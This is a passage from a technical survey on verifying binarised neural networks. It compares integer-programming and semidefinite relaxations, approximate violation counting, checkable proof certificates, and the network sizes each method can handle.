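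- **h1 fires or h2 fires.** If h1 is silent, x1 is its only match, so x2 = x3 = −1. Then h2 matches on x1 and x2 and fires.
- **h1 fires or h3 is silent.** If h1 is silent, again x2 = x3 = −1. Then h3 has no matches and is silent.
- **h2 fires or h3 is silent.** If h2 is silent, x1 is its only match, so x2 = +1 and x3 = −1. Then h3 has one match and is silent.

The output neuron y fires if at least two of the conditions "h1 fires", "h2 fires" and "h3 is silent" hold. No two of them can fail together, because that would contradict one of the pair facts. So at least two always hold, and y always fires.

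The same argument works in the linear relaxation. We again treat y as a comparison between two classes with opposite weights. If y has m matches, the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is 6 − 4m.

| What the program uses | Fewest matches in y | Highest score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on each hidden neuron alone | 0 | 6 |
| Relaxed big-M inequalities | 1 | 2 |
| The same, plus the three pair facts | 1.5 | 0 |
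| Whole-number outputs | 2 | −2 |

Each pair fact becomes an inequality, such as h1 + h2 ≥ 1. Adding the three inequalities counts every match in y twice and gives 2m ≥ 3, so m ≥ 1.5. The score difference is then at most 0, which proves the property without branching.

On this small network, the single-neuron hulls also reduce the score difference to 0, because the relaxation keeps x2 and x3 as variables that all three neurons share. This advantage fades quickly in the tests on larger networks.

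### The full procedure

Kim and Luedtke first try the cheap steps and go on to the others only if necessary:

1. Fix as many neurons as possible, layer by layer, with the arithmetic above.
2. Add these fixed values to the integer program and let the solver process one node. If the upper bound is zero or less, the property holds. If the solver finds a solution with a positive value, that solution is a counterexample.
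3. If neither happens, look for pair facts in each layer. Use the pair facts of the previous layer to try again to fix neurons that are still open.
4. Add everything to the integer program and run the full search. Stop as soon as the sign of the maximum is known.

The facts exclude only patterns that no permitted input can produce, so the final search misses no counterexamples. The method is therefore sound and complete.

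Checking every pair would take too long. Each condition in a pair can be "fires" or "is silent", so a layer with 100 open neurons has 4,950 pairs and 19,800 candidate facts. The program keeps a collection of patterns that satisfy everything proved so far, and skips any candidate that one of these patterns violates. It ranks the rest by how often their two conditions hold in the collection, tests the most promising first, and stops testing a layer after 100 failures in a row.

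The experiments left out pair facts in the first hidden layer, although the pairs in the running network belong to that layer. With 784 pixels and a small limit on the total change, one perturbation can usually push two neurons as far as possible at once by using pixels that affect both in the desired way. Both conditions can then fail together if neither neuron is fixed. In the running network, by contrast, silencing h1 requires x2 = −1 and silencing h2 requires x2 = +1, so the two goals conflict. Such conflicts should be more common under an l∞ limit, where every pixel can change and the pixels used to push one neuron further often pull the other back.

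### What the method achieved

Kim and Luedtke trained nine digit networks with two to four hidden layers. The largest had layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and an error rate of 2.32%. For each network they took ten images, one of each digit, and searched for the largest l1 limit at which a method could prove robustness. They started at 1, doubled the limit until a proof failed, and then narrowed the range, making six attempts in all. Each attempt could run for up to an hour on a desktop computer.

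The methods had 445 combinations of network, image and limit in common:

| | Single program | With hull inequalities | With fixed neurons | With fixed neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled within an hour | 376 | 370 | 388 | 431 |
| Mean time | 211.7 s | 258.9 s | 40.6 s | 25.5 s |
| Mean number of nodes | 9,228 | 9,501 | 78 | 7.3 |

The means are shifted geometric means, which give less weight to very long runs, and a timeout counts as one hour. Fixing neurons made the program about five times as fast but settled only 12 more cases, so it mainly sped up cases that the plain program could already settle. Adding the pairs settled another 43 and helped most in deeper networks. On the largest one, the relaxation gap fell from 180% to 109% with fixed neurons, and to 14% when the pairs were added.

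The hull inequalities did not help. They could not cover the first hidden layer in this test because they require two-valued inputs and the pixels had 256 levels.

The comparison includes only limits that all four methods attempted, which leaves out many of the larger limits that only the full method reached. The largest network contributed just 25 of the 445 cases. The largest proved l1 limits, averaged over the ten images, give a fuller picture:

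| Hidden layers | One program per class | Single program | With fixed neurons | With fixed neurons and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.55 | 6.35 | 6.55 | 7.35 |
| 300, 200, 100, 100 | 2.51 | 3.89 | 3.99 | 5.28 |
| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 0.64 | 2.17 | 2.34 | 3.88 |

On the smallest network, all the methods reached the same limit and none of the single-program runs timed out, so 7.23 is close to the network's actual robustness, within the accuracy of the six-step search. On the largest network, 3.88 is only what the method could prove, and the true figure may be higher.

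A limit of 3.88 is very small for an image of 784 pixels. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so changing four pixels from black to white would exceed it. Spread evenly over the whole image, it allows each pixel to change by about 1.3 of its 255 grey steps. With one program per class, the proved limit is 0.64, which is less than the change of a single pixel from black to white.

Kim and Luedtke also tested other distance limits on the network with layers of 200, 100 and 100. The full method reached an average l∞ limit of 0.032, or about eight grey steps per pixel, compared with 0.026 for the plain single program. Fixing neurons alone saved no time under l∞ limits because every pixel can move. A limit of 0.032 can shift a first-layer sum by as much as 25, so far fewer neurons are guaranteed not to change. Adding pairs cut the mean time from 101 to 45 seconds. For l2 limits, fixing neurons raised the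 average proved limit from 0.051 to 0.247, and adding pairs raised it to 0.312.

### Keep track of products between signals

Another way to tighten the relaxation is to include products of signals, which record whether two neurons agree. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, do this. (This Yang is not the one whose SAT solver produces checkable proofs.) They describe a neuron with output a and sum s + b, where b is its bias, by two conditions:

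a² = 1 and a(s + b) ≥ 0.

The first condition makes a equal to −1 or +1, and the second gives it the same sign as the sum. Verification then means minimising the right class's score minus a wrong class's score under these conditions. Like the original problem, this is hard to solve exactly.

The relaxation replaces each product of two signals with a separate variable, which need not equal the actual product, and arranges these variables in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of signals, when computed from these variables, is non-negative. Such a problem is called a semidefinite program.

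Three ±1 signals p, q and r show what the requirement adds. If each product could be −1 independently, pq + pr + qr could be −3, which would require each signal to differ from both of the others. But (p + q + r)², which equals 3 + 2(pq + pr + qr), cannot be negative, so the sum of the products is at least −1.5. The true minimum is −1, so the semidefinite bound is not exact, but it excludes most of the impossible range between −3 and −1.

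The basic version is not good enough. Yang and colleagues prove that for any network with at least two hidden layers, there is some objective for which it gives a worse bound than the linear relaxation. They therefore replace the sign condition with two stronger ones and add two conditions that every real pattern satisfies automatically. With n non-zero weights, s always lies between −n and n, so two of the four conditions are

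(a − 1)(s + b) ≥ 0 and (a + 1)(n − s) ≥ 0.

Adding these two conditions cancels the product a·s and leaves (n + b)a ≥ 2(s + b) − (n + b), which is one of the inequalities in the linear relaxation. The other two conditions give the second inequality in the same way. The improved bound is therefore never worse than the linear one.

The word "sparse" in the title refers to splitting the large matrix into smaller ones. For a network with 784 input pixels and two hidden layers of 500 neurons each, one matrix would have to cover 1,784 signals. The method instead uses 1,284 overlapping groups of 501 signals, each made up of the first hidden layer and either one pixel or one second-layer neuron. Splitting the matrix this way doesn't weaken the bound.

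They tested two digit networks of this size, each with more than 95% accuracy. The following results are for 100 images on the network with more zero weights (34%), with ten minutes per image for the exact integer program:

| Largest change per pixel, in grey steps | Proved by linear relaxation | Proved by semidefinite relaxation | Proved by exact program | Counterexamples from exact program | Semidefinite time | Exact time |
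|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83 | 91 | 95 | 3 | 3.6 s | 0.04 s |
| 0.5 | 31 | 60 | 94 | 4 | 6.7 s | 1.2 s |
| 1 | 1 | 21 | 50 | 15 | 10.8 s | 252 s |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 38 s | 428 s |

The semidefinite relaxation proved far more cases than the linear one, but fewer than the exact program at every limit in the table. It also gives no counterexamples, so a failed proof leaves the query open. Its average times are lower at the larger limits partly because the exact program spent a long time on images that the relaxation could not prove. On the images that the relaxation proved at one grey step, the exact program took 1.4 seconds and the relaxation took 8.2. At 1.5 steps, the exact program took 192 seconds and the relaxation took 27. In a further test at 1.75 steps, the relaxation proved two images in about 40 seconds each, while the exact program timed out on both.

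These limits are tiny. Those below one step allow no change to an 8-bit image, whose pixels can change only by whole steps, but they matter for inputs that vary continuously, which this method accepts without rounding.

The relaxation had a larger advantage under l2 limits, which add a quadratic constraint to the exact program. At the largest l2 limit on the same network, the relaxation proved 13 images robust and took 34 seconds on average, while the exact program proved 6 and took 556 seconds.

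Zero weights also helped. On randomly generated networks with no zero weights and two to five hidden layers of 100 neurons, a single bound took between 7 and 37 minutes on a server. The bounds were much tighter than the linear ones. For example, one was −27 instead of −78, and a positive bound would have been a proof.

Yang and colleagues also warn about rounding errors in integer programming solvers, which calculate in floating point. If a solver computes a neuron's sum as −0.00000000000002, the true value may be zero or more, and the solver may give the neuron the wrong output. They therefore required a margin of 10⁻⁷ in the exact program. For the semidefinite bound, they can enclose the rounding errors in intervals to get a bound that is certain to be valid. Kim and Luedtke's rounded thresholds reduce the danger, because the smallest sum that makes a neuron fire and the largest that leaves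 it silent are 2 apart in the later layers and 2/255 apart in the first. This separation does not remove errors in the solver's bounds, which are still calculated in floating point.

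## Count the violations and check the proof

The methods so far return either a counterexample or the verdict "proved". A counterexample doesn't show how common violations are, and "proved" is only as reliable as the solver. Counting the violations helps with the first problem, and proofs that a separate program can check help with the second.

### What a count adds

We may learn little from knowing that a violation exists. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-input network and the trigger x3 = 1. Four inputs contain the trigger, and the original network assigns one of them to the attacker's target class. After the attacker sets one weight to 0, the network assigns two of them to that class. The existence query returns "yes" for both networks, so only the count shows the change.

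Dividing the count by the number of permitted inputs gives the probability that a randomly chosen permitted input violates the property. In 2019, Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that estimates such counts for BNNs. They call this quantitative verification. They tested NPAQ on 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and it answered 1,025 of 1,056 queries within 24 hours each.

To measure robustness, they shrank images of digits to 100 black-and-white pixels and counted how many ways of flipping a few pixels led to a wrong answer. The table gives averages over 30 images, with the number of timeouts in brackets.

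| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% (4) |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% (1) | 21.2% (4) | 38.7% (17) |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the most accurate network also has the most violations. This is true only in the last column, where that network's average covers 13 of the 30 images. With up to four flips, the network with layers of 50 and 20 has more violations.

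To study trojan attacks, they trained networks to respond to a trigger and counted how many of the 2⁹⁶ possible images containing it were classified as the target class. One network assigned the target class to 77.7% of the test images with the trigger, but to only 0.19% of all possible images with it. Most of the possible images are noise, so the lower figure doesn't show that the attack is harmless.

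The fairness queries used census records with 66 binary features. In one network, changing a person's gender from female to male raised the predicted income from low to high for 9.1% of all possible records and lowered it for 2.1%. In another network trained on the same data, the change raised the prediction for 5.8% and lowered it for 10.2%. An existence query would find both effects in each network, but it would not show that increases are more common in the first and decreases in the second.

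Simpler methods can often produce such figures. Running a network on 10,000 random inputs would usually estimate a share of 20% to within one percentage point. Baluta and colleagues point out that sampling fails when violations are rare. If one input in a billion violates the property, a million samples will almost certainly contain no violations. But their robustness queries are small enough to count the violations exactly by brute force. Each has at most about 75 million permitted inputs, which a program evaluating a million images a second can check in 75 seconds.

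### Halve the solutions at random

A finished decision diagram gives an exact count in one pass, but the diagram may not fit in memory. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013), in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, introduced ApproxMC, which needs only a SAT solver and was the first approximate counter to handle large formulas made of clauses. It uses random parity constraints. Each one picks some of the variables at random and requires an odd number of them to be true, or an even number. The current version works as follows:

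1. Search for solutions one by one. If there are fewer than a fixed threshold, the count is exact and the program stops.
2. Otherwise, draw random parity constraints. Each variable has a 50% chance of being in a constraint, and a coin toss decides between "odd" and "even". Any given solution then satisfies the constraint with probability ½.
3. Find the smallest number m of constraints that brings the number of remaining solutions below the threshold. If c solutions remain, the estimate is c × 2ᵐ.
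4. Repeat this with new constraints several times and take the median of the estimates.

In the running network, four inputs make h1 fire. The constraint "an odd number of x1 and x2 are +1" keeps two of them, which gives the correct estimate of 2 × 2 = 4. But the constraint "an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 are +1" keeps only (+1, +1, +1), which gives an estimate of 2. Such errors matter less when more solutions remain, so the threshold has to be well above 1.

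*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with ten variables and 180 solutions. One constraint leaves about 90 solutions, which is above the threshold of 73, and two leave about 45. In one round, 51 solutions remained after two constraints, so the estimate was 51 × 4 = 204. The median estimate over nine rounds was 184.

If N is the true number of solutions, the program guarantees that

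N/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε)N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses the tolerance ε and the confidence 1 − δ. The usual settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so for N = 180 the estimate lies between 100 and 324 with a probability of at least 80%. A single round can miss this range with a probability of up to 36%. The median of nine rounds misses it only if at least five rounds do, and the probability of that is at most 18.9%.

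This is a loose guarantee for comparing networks. Each true count could be 1.8 times higher or lower than its estimate, so two estimates must differ by a factor of more than 1.8² = 3.24 before the guarantee alone shows which true count is larger. Baluta and colleagues report that 11 of 16 networks had more violations after training on altered images than before. None of these estimates doubled, so the guarantee doesn't establish that any of the true counts rose.

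In practice, the errors appear to be much smaller. In the fairness tests, the shares of records whose prediction rises, falls or stays the same should add up to 100%. NPAQ estimated each share separately, and the totals were between 98% and 103%. Lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 in three queries changed the counts by about 10% at most, but took about 16 times as long on average because the threshold rises from 73 to about 1,300 solutions per round. A safety argument that depends on a comparison should use the smaller ε.

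The program also has to count inputs, and their number may differ from the formula's number of solutions. Baluta and colleagues encode neurons with sorting circuits, which add extra variables. Encoded this way, the condition that x1 and x3 are both true has two solutions, although only one input satisfies it, because one extra variable can be either true or false. They therefore count only distinct assignments to the inputs, and prove that this gives the right number for their encoding.

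*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that a neural network's output is safe when its input follows a given distribution. Yang and colleagues, whose SAT solver produces checkable proofs, are therefore too pessimistic when they write that quantitative verification is out of reach for more general networks.

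### Why "proved" needs checking

Running the network is enough to confirm a counterexample, but the verdict "proved" allows no such test, and solvers contain bugs.

Neural network verifiers, which mostly handle ordinary networks, have given many wrong answers in their annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect results for eight of the 13 tools. The winner had one, the fourth-placed tool had 94, and an early prototype had 955. These totals include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so not all of the incorrect results are false proofs.

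The competition can also miss false proofs. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the same rule for the previous year. A false proof therefore usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

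### A proof that a simple program can check

Yang and colleagues provide such proofs for BNNs with three programs:

1. The solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, applies each neuron's threshold rule directly, as MiniSatCS does. It also handles parity constraints, which the counter needs. It writes the clauses it derives to a file.
2. A translator adds the earlier steps that each clause depends on.
3. The checker, cake_xlrup-BNN, confirms every step. A formal proof shows that the checker itself is correct, down to the machine code that the computer runs.

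Users need to trust only the checker. If either of the other programs makes a mistake that invalidates the proof, the checker rejects it.

MiniSatCS doesn't produce such proofs, because standard proof formats have no step for "this clause follows from a neuron's rule". Yang and colleagues added such a step. The following proof, in simplified notation, shows that the running network outputs +1 whenever x1 is +1. It starts from the violation, x1 = +1 and y = −1.

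| Step | Derived clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h1 = +1 or x2 = −1 | rule for h1 |
| 2 | h2 = +1 or x2 = +1 | rule for h2 |
| 3 | h2 = −1 or h3 = +1 | rule for y |
| 4 | h3 = −1 or x2 = +1 | rule for h3 |
| 5 | h1 = +1 | steps 1 to 4 |
| 6 | h2 = −1 | step 5 and rule for y |
| 7 | h3 = +1 | step 5 and rule for y |
| 8 | x3 = +1 | step 7 and rule for h3 |
| 9 | contradiction | steps 6 and 8 and rule for h2 |

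To check a step, the checker assumes the derived clause is false and looks for a contradiction. For step 1, it assumes h1 = −1 and x2 = +1. Since x1 is also +1, h1 has two matches and must fire, which contradicts h1 = −1. For step 5, it assumes h1 = −1. Step 1 then gives x2 = −1, step 2 gives h2 = +1, step 3 gives h3 = +1 and step 4 gives x2 = +1, which contradicts x2 = −1. The checker never needs to guess a value, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

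### The bug that the checker exposed

The bug that Yang and colleagues found in their own solver affected silent neurons. The solver stores every neuron's rule in the form "at least k of these literals are true", and when a neuron is silent, it keeps this form by negating the literals. For h2, this gives "at least two of not x1, x2 and not x3 are true".

The solver also records the sign with which each variable appears, so that it can update its tally when the variable receives a value. The program negated the literals but did not update this record. In the running network, with h2 silent, setting x1 to +1 would then count towards the two literals that must be true, although it makes one of them false. The solver could draw false conclusions from the wrong tally.

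Yang and colleagues report that the bug was hard to find by ordinary testing. They discovered it when they ran benchmark queries through the proof checker.

### Certify an estimated count

An approximate count needs a different kind of certificate, because even a correct run can give an estimate outside the guaranteed range. Tan and colleagues divide the work into two parts. A formal proof, which they had to write only once, establishes the guarantee for the algorithm. The certificate then shows that a particular run followed the algorithm. With the usual settings, if the formula has at least 73 solutions, the certificate contains the following for each round:

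- the number m of parity constraints
- at least 73 solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints, which shows that fewer than m constraints would not have been enough
- all the solutions that remain after m constraints

A separate proof of unsatisfiability confirms that the last list is complete. Nine rounds therefore need only nine such proofs, however often the counter called its solver.

In this work, Tan and colleagues also found a bug in the solver's handling of parity constraints, a slight bias in the counter's random bits and a missing condition in the published analysis of the algorithm.

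The certificate doesn't show that the bits were random, so users have to trust where they came from. With δ = 0.2, up to one run in five may give an estimate outside the range and still have a valid certificate. Someone with an interest in the result could repeat the count until the number suited them, so whoever judges the verification should supply the random bits.

### Results with certificates

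Yang and colleagues extended the certified counter to neuron rules and tested both the solver and the counter on 960 robustness queries from Baluta and colleagues. No violation exists in 125 of them, so the answer needs a proof. The solver and the checker each had up to 500 seconds per query and 16 GB of memory. The comparison included a solver for clauses and one for pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over 0/1 variables.

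| Form of the neuron rules | Solver | Solved | Solved and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses | CaDiCaL | 77 | 77 |
| Pseudo-Boolean constraints | RoundingSat | 123 | 67 |
| Threshold rules used directly | CryptoMiniSat-BNN | 125 | 124 |

RoundingSat solved almost every query, but its proof checker finished only 67 of the proofs in time, which a comparison of solving times alone would not have shown.

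For counting, each program had up to 5,000 seconds per query, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

| Form of the neuron rules | Counted | Counted and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 663 | 41 |
| Threshold rules used directly | 832 | 827 |

The clause version failed mostly at the checking stage. Its formulas contain a huge number of extra variables, and the certificate has to record each one's value in every solution. The direct version needs no such variables.

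Yang and colleagues report that their method was nine times as fast as the clause method for proofs and 218 times as fast for counts, including the time for checking. These averages cover only queries that both methods finished, so the figure for counts comes from at most 41 of the 960 queries, probably among the easier ones.

The benchmark is also small. Its images have only 100 pixels, of which at most five change, so brute force could answer each query in about 75 seconds or less, as calculated above. The results are good evidence that using the threshold rules directly makes certification faster, but they don't show how the method performs when there are too many inputs to list.

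### Check the translation separately

A certificate covers the formula that the solver received, not the step that translated the trained network into that formula. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, a neuron with three inputs needs at least 1.065 matches to fire, which rounds up to 2. If the translation program rounded down to 1 instead, the neuron in the formula would fire on seven of the eight input combinations instead of four. The solver could then prove a property of the wrong network, and the checker would accept the proof.

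The certificate doesn't cover the choice of property either. If someone enters a limit of two flipped pixels when the safety case requires five, the proof is valid but doesn't establish the required property. The person signing off the verification should therefore receive the weights, the translation program and a plain statement of the property along with the certificate. They can then regenerate the formula, confirm it matches the one the checker used, and test it against the deployed network as described earlier.

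## Judge whether a network is within reach

Whether a verifier finishes depends more on how many neurons can change their output within the permitted inputs than on how many weights the network has. Published records for network size still give a first idea of what is within reach, if we read them alongside the inputs, the permitted change and how the network was trained.

### The largest networks reported

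| Method | Largest network | Inputs | Permitted change | Time per query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit focal sets | Baaj and Prade: a single neuron, as an example | 4, two-valued | none tested | none reported | Rules for the neuron |
| Decision diagrams | Zhang and colleagues: four hidden layers of 50 | 784, black or white | up to 5 flipped pixels | limit 8 hours, average 272 s | Exact count for each class |
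| SAT through clauses | Narodytska and colleagues (2020): hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100, most weights removed | 784, black or white | up to 5 grey levels per pixel | most images within 100 s | Proof or counterexample |
| SAT with threshold rules used directly | Jia and Rinard: four convolutional layers, then two layers of 512 | 3,072 colour values, coarsely rounded | 8/255 per value | limit 120 s, average 0.18 s | Proof or counterexample |
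| Integer programming with layerwise bounds | Kim and Luedtke: hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 | 784, with 256 levels | 3.88 in total, on average | limit 1 hour | Proof or counterexample |

No scaling results have been published for the capacity description itself. The solvers in the other rows start from the same threshold rules, so the description can be used to verify networks as large as the chosen solver can handle.

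We can't rank the rows by network size, because networks with the same layer sizes can have very different numbers of connections. Jia and Rinard also trained a digit network with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100, the same as Kim and Luedtke's largest, and the two have similar accuracies (97.1% and 97.7%). Fully connected, these layers have 623,000 weights. Jia and Rinard's version kept only 18,000 of them, while Kim and Luedtke describe their networks as dense.

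Counting neurons doesn't help much either. Jia and Rinard's large convolutional network for colour images has about 62,000 hidden neurons, while Kim and Luedtke's largest network has 1,100. But Jia and Rinard trained theirs to suit the solver. Without the penalty on high thresholds, the same design took over 2,400 seconds on average to verify per digit image.

The permitted changes differ just as much. Flipping up to five of 784 pixels gives about 2.5 trillion inputs. If a network rounds 3,072 colour values so coarsely that each can take two levels, there can be 10⁹²⁵ inputs. The figure of 3.88 is an average of the largest limits proved, not a limit set in advance.

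### What makes each method fail

As **width** grows, listing focal sets explicitly becomes impractical first, since a neuron with 30 inputs and τ = 15 already has 155 million of them. Clause encodings remain practical for wider neurons, but a sequential counter still needs about n²/4 variables for a neuron with n inputs and a threshold near n/2. For a dense network with 784 two-valued inputs and hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, the total is about 100 million variables. If 97% of the weights are removed and the remaining 18,000 are spread evenly, each neuron has about 16 inputs and the total falls to about 80,000. A solver that uses the threshold rules directly avoids this quadratic growth because it stores one literal per connection.

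Width also slows integer programming. In Kim and Luedtke's tests, the plain single program took 29 seconds on average with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and 780 seconds with layers of 300 and 200. Fixing neurons and adding pair facts reduced these times to 7 and 63 seconds. Both methods ran on the same cases for each network, but the cases differed between networks, so the times indicate the effect of width only roughly.

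**The size of the input region** matters most for decision diagrams, which have to describe the output on every permitted input. A SAT solver can discard a huge group of inputs after one conflict, so a large region is a problem for it mainly when the region leaves many neurons undecided.

**The number of undecided neurons** largely determines how long a SAT or integer programming solver has to search. It can be computed quickly before the search from bounds on each neuron's match count. If u neurons in the first layer are undecided, that layer has at most 2ᵘ possible output patterns. With u = 20, that is about a million, and a program can run the rest of the network on all of them in seconds. If every pattern gives an acceptable output, the property holds.

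If some pattern gives a wrong output, the program still has to check whether a permitted input produces it. In the running example with x1 = +1, four of the eight hidden patterns make y output −1, but no permitted input produces any of them.

**Depth** mainly weakens the relaxation in an integer program. With hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons, Kim and Luedtke's plain program finished all 60 cases. With a third layer of 100, it timed out on 9 of 55, and with a fourth, on 12 of 52. The full method reduced these timeouts to 1 and 4. Depth alone is less of a problem for decision diagrams if the layers are narrow and few hidden patterns can occur.

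**Inputs with many levels** need extra variables in a SAT formula. A pixel that can move eight grey steps in either direction needs 16 variables in unary, so a neuron that reads 784 such pixels becomes a constraint over 12,544 literals. Coarser rounding or an integer program avoids this. An integer program can also handle continuous inputs if it leaves a small margin around each threshold.

### Comparisons on the same queries

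The clearest evidence on SAT solvers comes from Yang and colleagues, who compared their solver with Jia and Rinard's older MiniSatCS on 960 robustness queries. Both answered every query. Their solver took at most 75 seconds on a query, compared with 309 seconds for MiniSatCS, and was twice as fast on average. On the 125 queries that needed a proof, their solver was on average 26 times as fast as a solver working on clauses and three times as fast as one working on linear inequalities. These ratios exclude proof-checking time.

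Counting the violations was much harder, even though the networks and regions were the same:

| Counter | Kind of count | Queries answered, out of 960 |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak, from clauses | Exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC, from clauses | Approximate | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB, from linear inequalities | Approximate | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN, from threshold rules | Approximate | 868 |

Another exact counter, PBCount, answered none. Someone who needs only a yes or no should therefore not start by asking for a count.

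There is no equally good comparison between SAT and integer programming. Kim and Luedtke compared integer programs only with one another, and Jia and Rinard tested alternative solvers but not an integer program for BNNs. Running MiniSatCS on Kim and Luedtke's dense networks would show how much its speed depends on sparse training.

### Comparison with verifiers for ordinary networks

In Jia and Rinard's comparison, described earlier, BNNs were faster to verify than ordinary networks. Most of the time on the ordinary networks went into building the problem, which requires bounds on the hidden neurons for each image. For the large ordinary network on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255, building took 336 seconds and solving took 30. For the binarised network, building took 0.17 seconds and solving took 0.01.

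A faster verifier can also prove more images robust. For changes of up to 0.3, 77.6% of digit images were verified as robust on the large binarised network, compared with 59.6% on the ordinary network of the same design. The ordinary network may still be more robust, because it withstood a gradient attack on more images (93.3% against 87.9%) and many of its verification queries timed out.

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, offers a harder test. Its traffic-sign benchmark, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, contains three binarised convolutional networks trained on German signs with 43 classes:

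| Image size | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 81.54% |

The two more accurate networks contain some real-valued parameters from batch normalisation. Each network has three images and five limits on how much every pixel value can change (1, 3, 5, 10 or 15). This makes 45 queries across the networks, each with a time limit of 480 seconds.

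In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, the tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries, proved none and left nine undecided. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found all 36 counterexamples, 34 of them within six seconds. Vibecheck found 22, and PyRAT found one. The other ten tools have no result on this benchmark. The results list no wrong answers here, although several of the same tools gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

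Eight of the nine undecided queries probably allow a change of only 1, the smallest limit. This assumes that the results list the five limits for each image in increasing order, as they appear to, since the first query in each group is usually the hardest. Counterexamples are easy to find at larger limits, but for these eight queries the tools found neither a counterexample nor a proof.

The number of parameters doesn't explain this failure. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved many queries on an ordinary image classifier with 138 million parameters, often in about nine seconds, though some of these queries may let only a few pixels change. α,β-CROWN mainly works by passing linear bounds from layer to layer. In an ordinary ReLU network, a small change in a neuron's sum changes its output by at most the same amount. The sign function can instead jump from −1 to +1, so each undecided neuron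 adds a large uncertainty to the next layer.

None of the solvers in the benchmark directly use BNN threshold rules, so the results show how well general verifiers handle accurate binarised networks, but not whether a specialised solver would settle the nine open queries.

The jump also makes counterexamples sensitive to rounding. Since 2026, the organisers have checked every counterexample against the exact input limits, using a fixed version of the software that runs the network. They tolerate a difference of 0.0001 in the outputs. This tolerance helps little if rounding flips a binarised neuron, because the scores can then change by whole units. A counterexample from a general verifier should always be run on the deployed network.

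### Continuous inputs and star sets

Some inputs, such as speeds and distances, vary continuously. For these, Kim and Luedtke cite a method by Ivashchenko and others (2023), which describes all the outputs the network can produce, or a larger set containing them, as a star set. If this set contains no misclassified output, the property holds.

A star set contains every point that can be reached by adding a weighted sum of fixed directions to a centre point, with linear limits on the coefficients. Applying a layer's weighted sums to a star gives exactly another star. If a neuron's sign varies across the star, an exact method splits the star into a part where the neuron outputs +1 and a part where it outputs −1. Once the method has done this for every undecided neuron in the first layer, that layer's outputs are constant within each part, so the program only has to run the remaining layers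 once per part.

The number of parts thus depends on the first layer and the number of inputs, and not on depth. With m first-layer neurons and d continuous inputs, there are at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

parts, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from m. For 100 neurons this gives 5,051 parts with two inputs and about 79 million with five, the number of inputs in a standard aircraft collision avoidance benchmark. The exact method is therefore promising for small controllers. With hundreds of pixels, the bound is useless unless most first-layer neurons are already decided. Enclosing several parts in one larger star saves time, but it can leave a true property unproved.

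### Logic-gate networks

A developer who can choose the architecture may prefer a logic-gate network. Each neuron reads only two bits and applies one Boolean operation, such as "and" or "exclusive or", chosen during training, so the finished network is an ordinary digital circuit.

Such a gate needs at most four clauses, so a million gates need at most four million. Narodytska and colleagues' 2017 formulas averaged five million clauses for 500 hidden neurons. The last layer typically gives each class a group of gates and counts how many output 1. Comparing the counts of two classes is another threshold rule, which a solver such as MiniSatCS can use directly.

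A short formula can still require a long search. Any Boolean formula can be built from two-input gates, so the existence question remains NP-complete. A fair comparison with BNNs would have to match accuracy as well as the number of clauses, because one BNN neuron can compute a function that would take many gates.

### "1-bit" language models

"1-bit" usually describes a language model's weights, but the threshold rule also needs two-valued activations. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T, released in 2025, has about two billion parameters and uses weights of −1, 0 and +1 in its linear layers. But its activations are 8-bit integers, so the method doesn't directly apply to it.

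The extra precision would make the encoding much larger. Kovásznai and others needed four threshold rules per neuron for signals with five levels, so 256 levels would take 255 per neuron. Every input would also need either 255 unary variables or eight bits with different weights.

Normalisation causes another difficulty. Batch normalisation in a BNN folds into a fixed threshold, but language models normally rescale activations using values calculated from the current input. When the model then rounds the activations to 8 bits, the scale determines which level each one gets, so the thresholds change with the input. The scale wouldn't matter if a sign function came next, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

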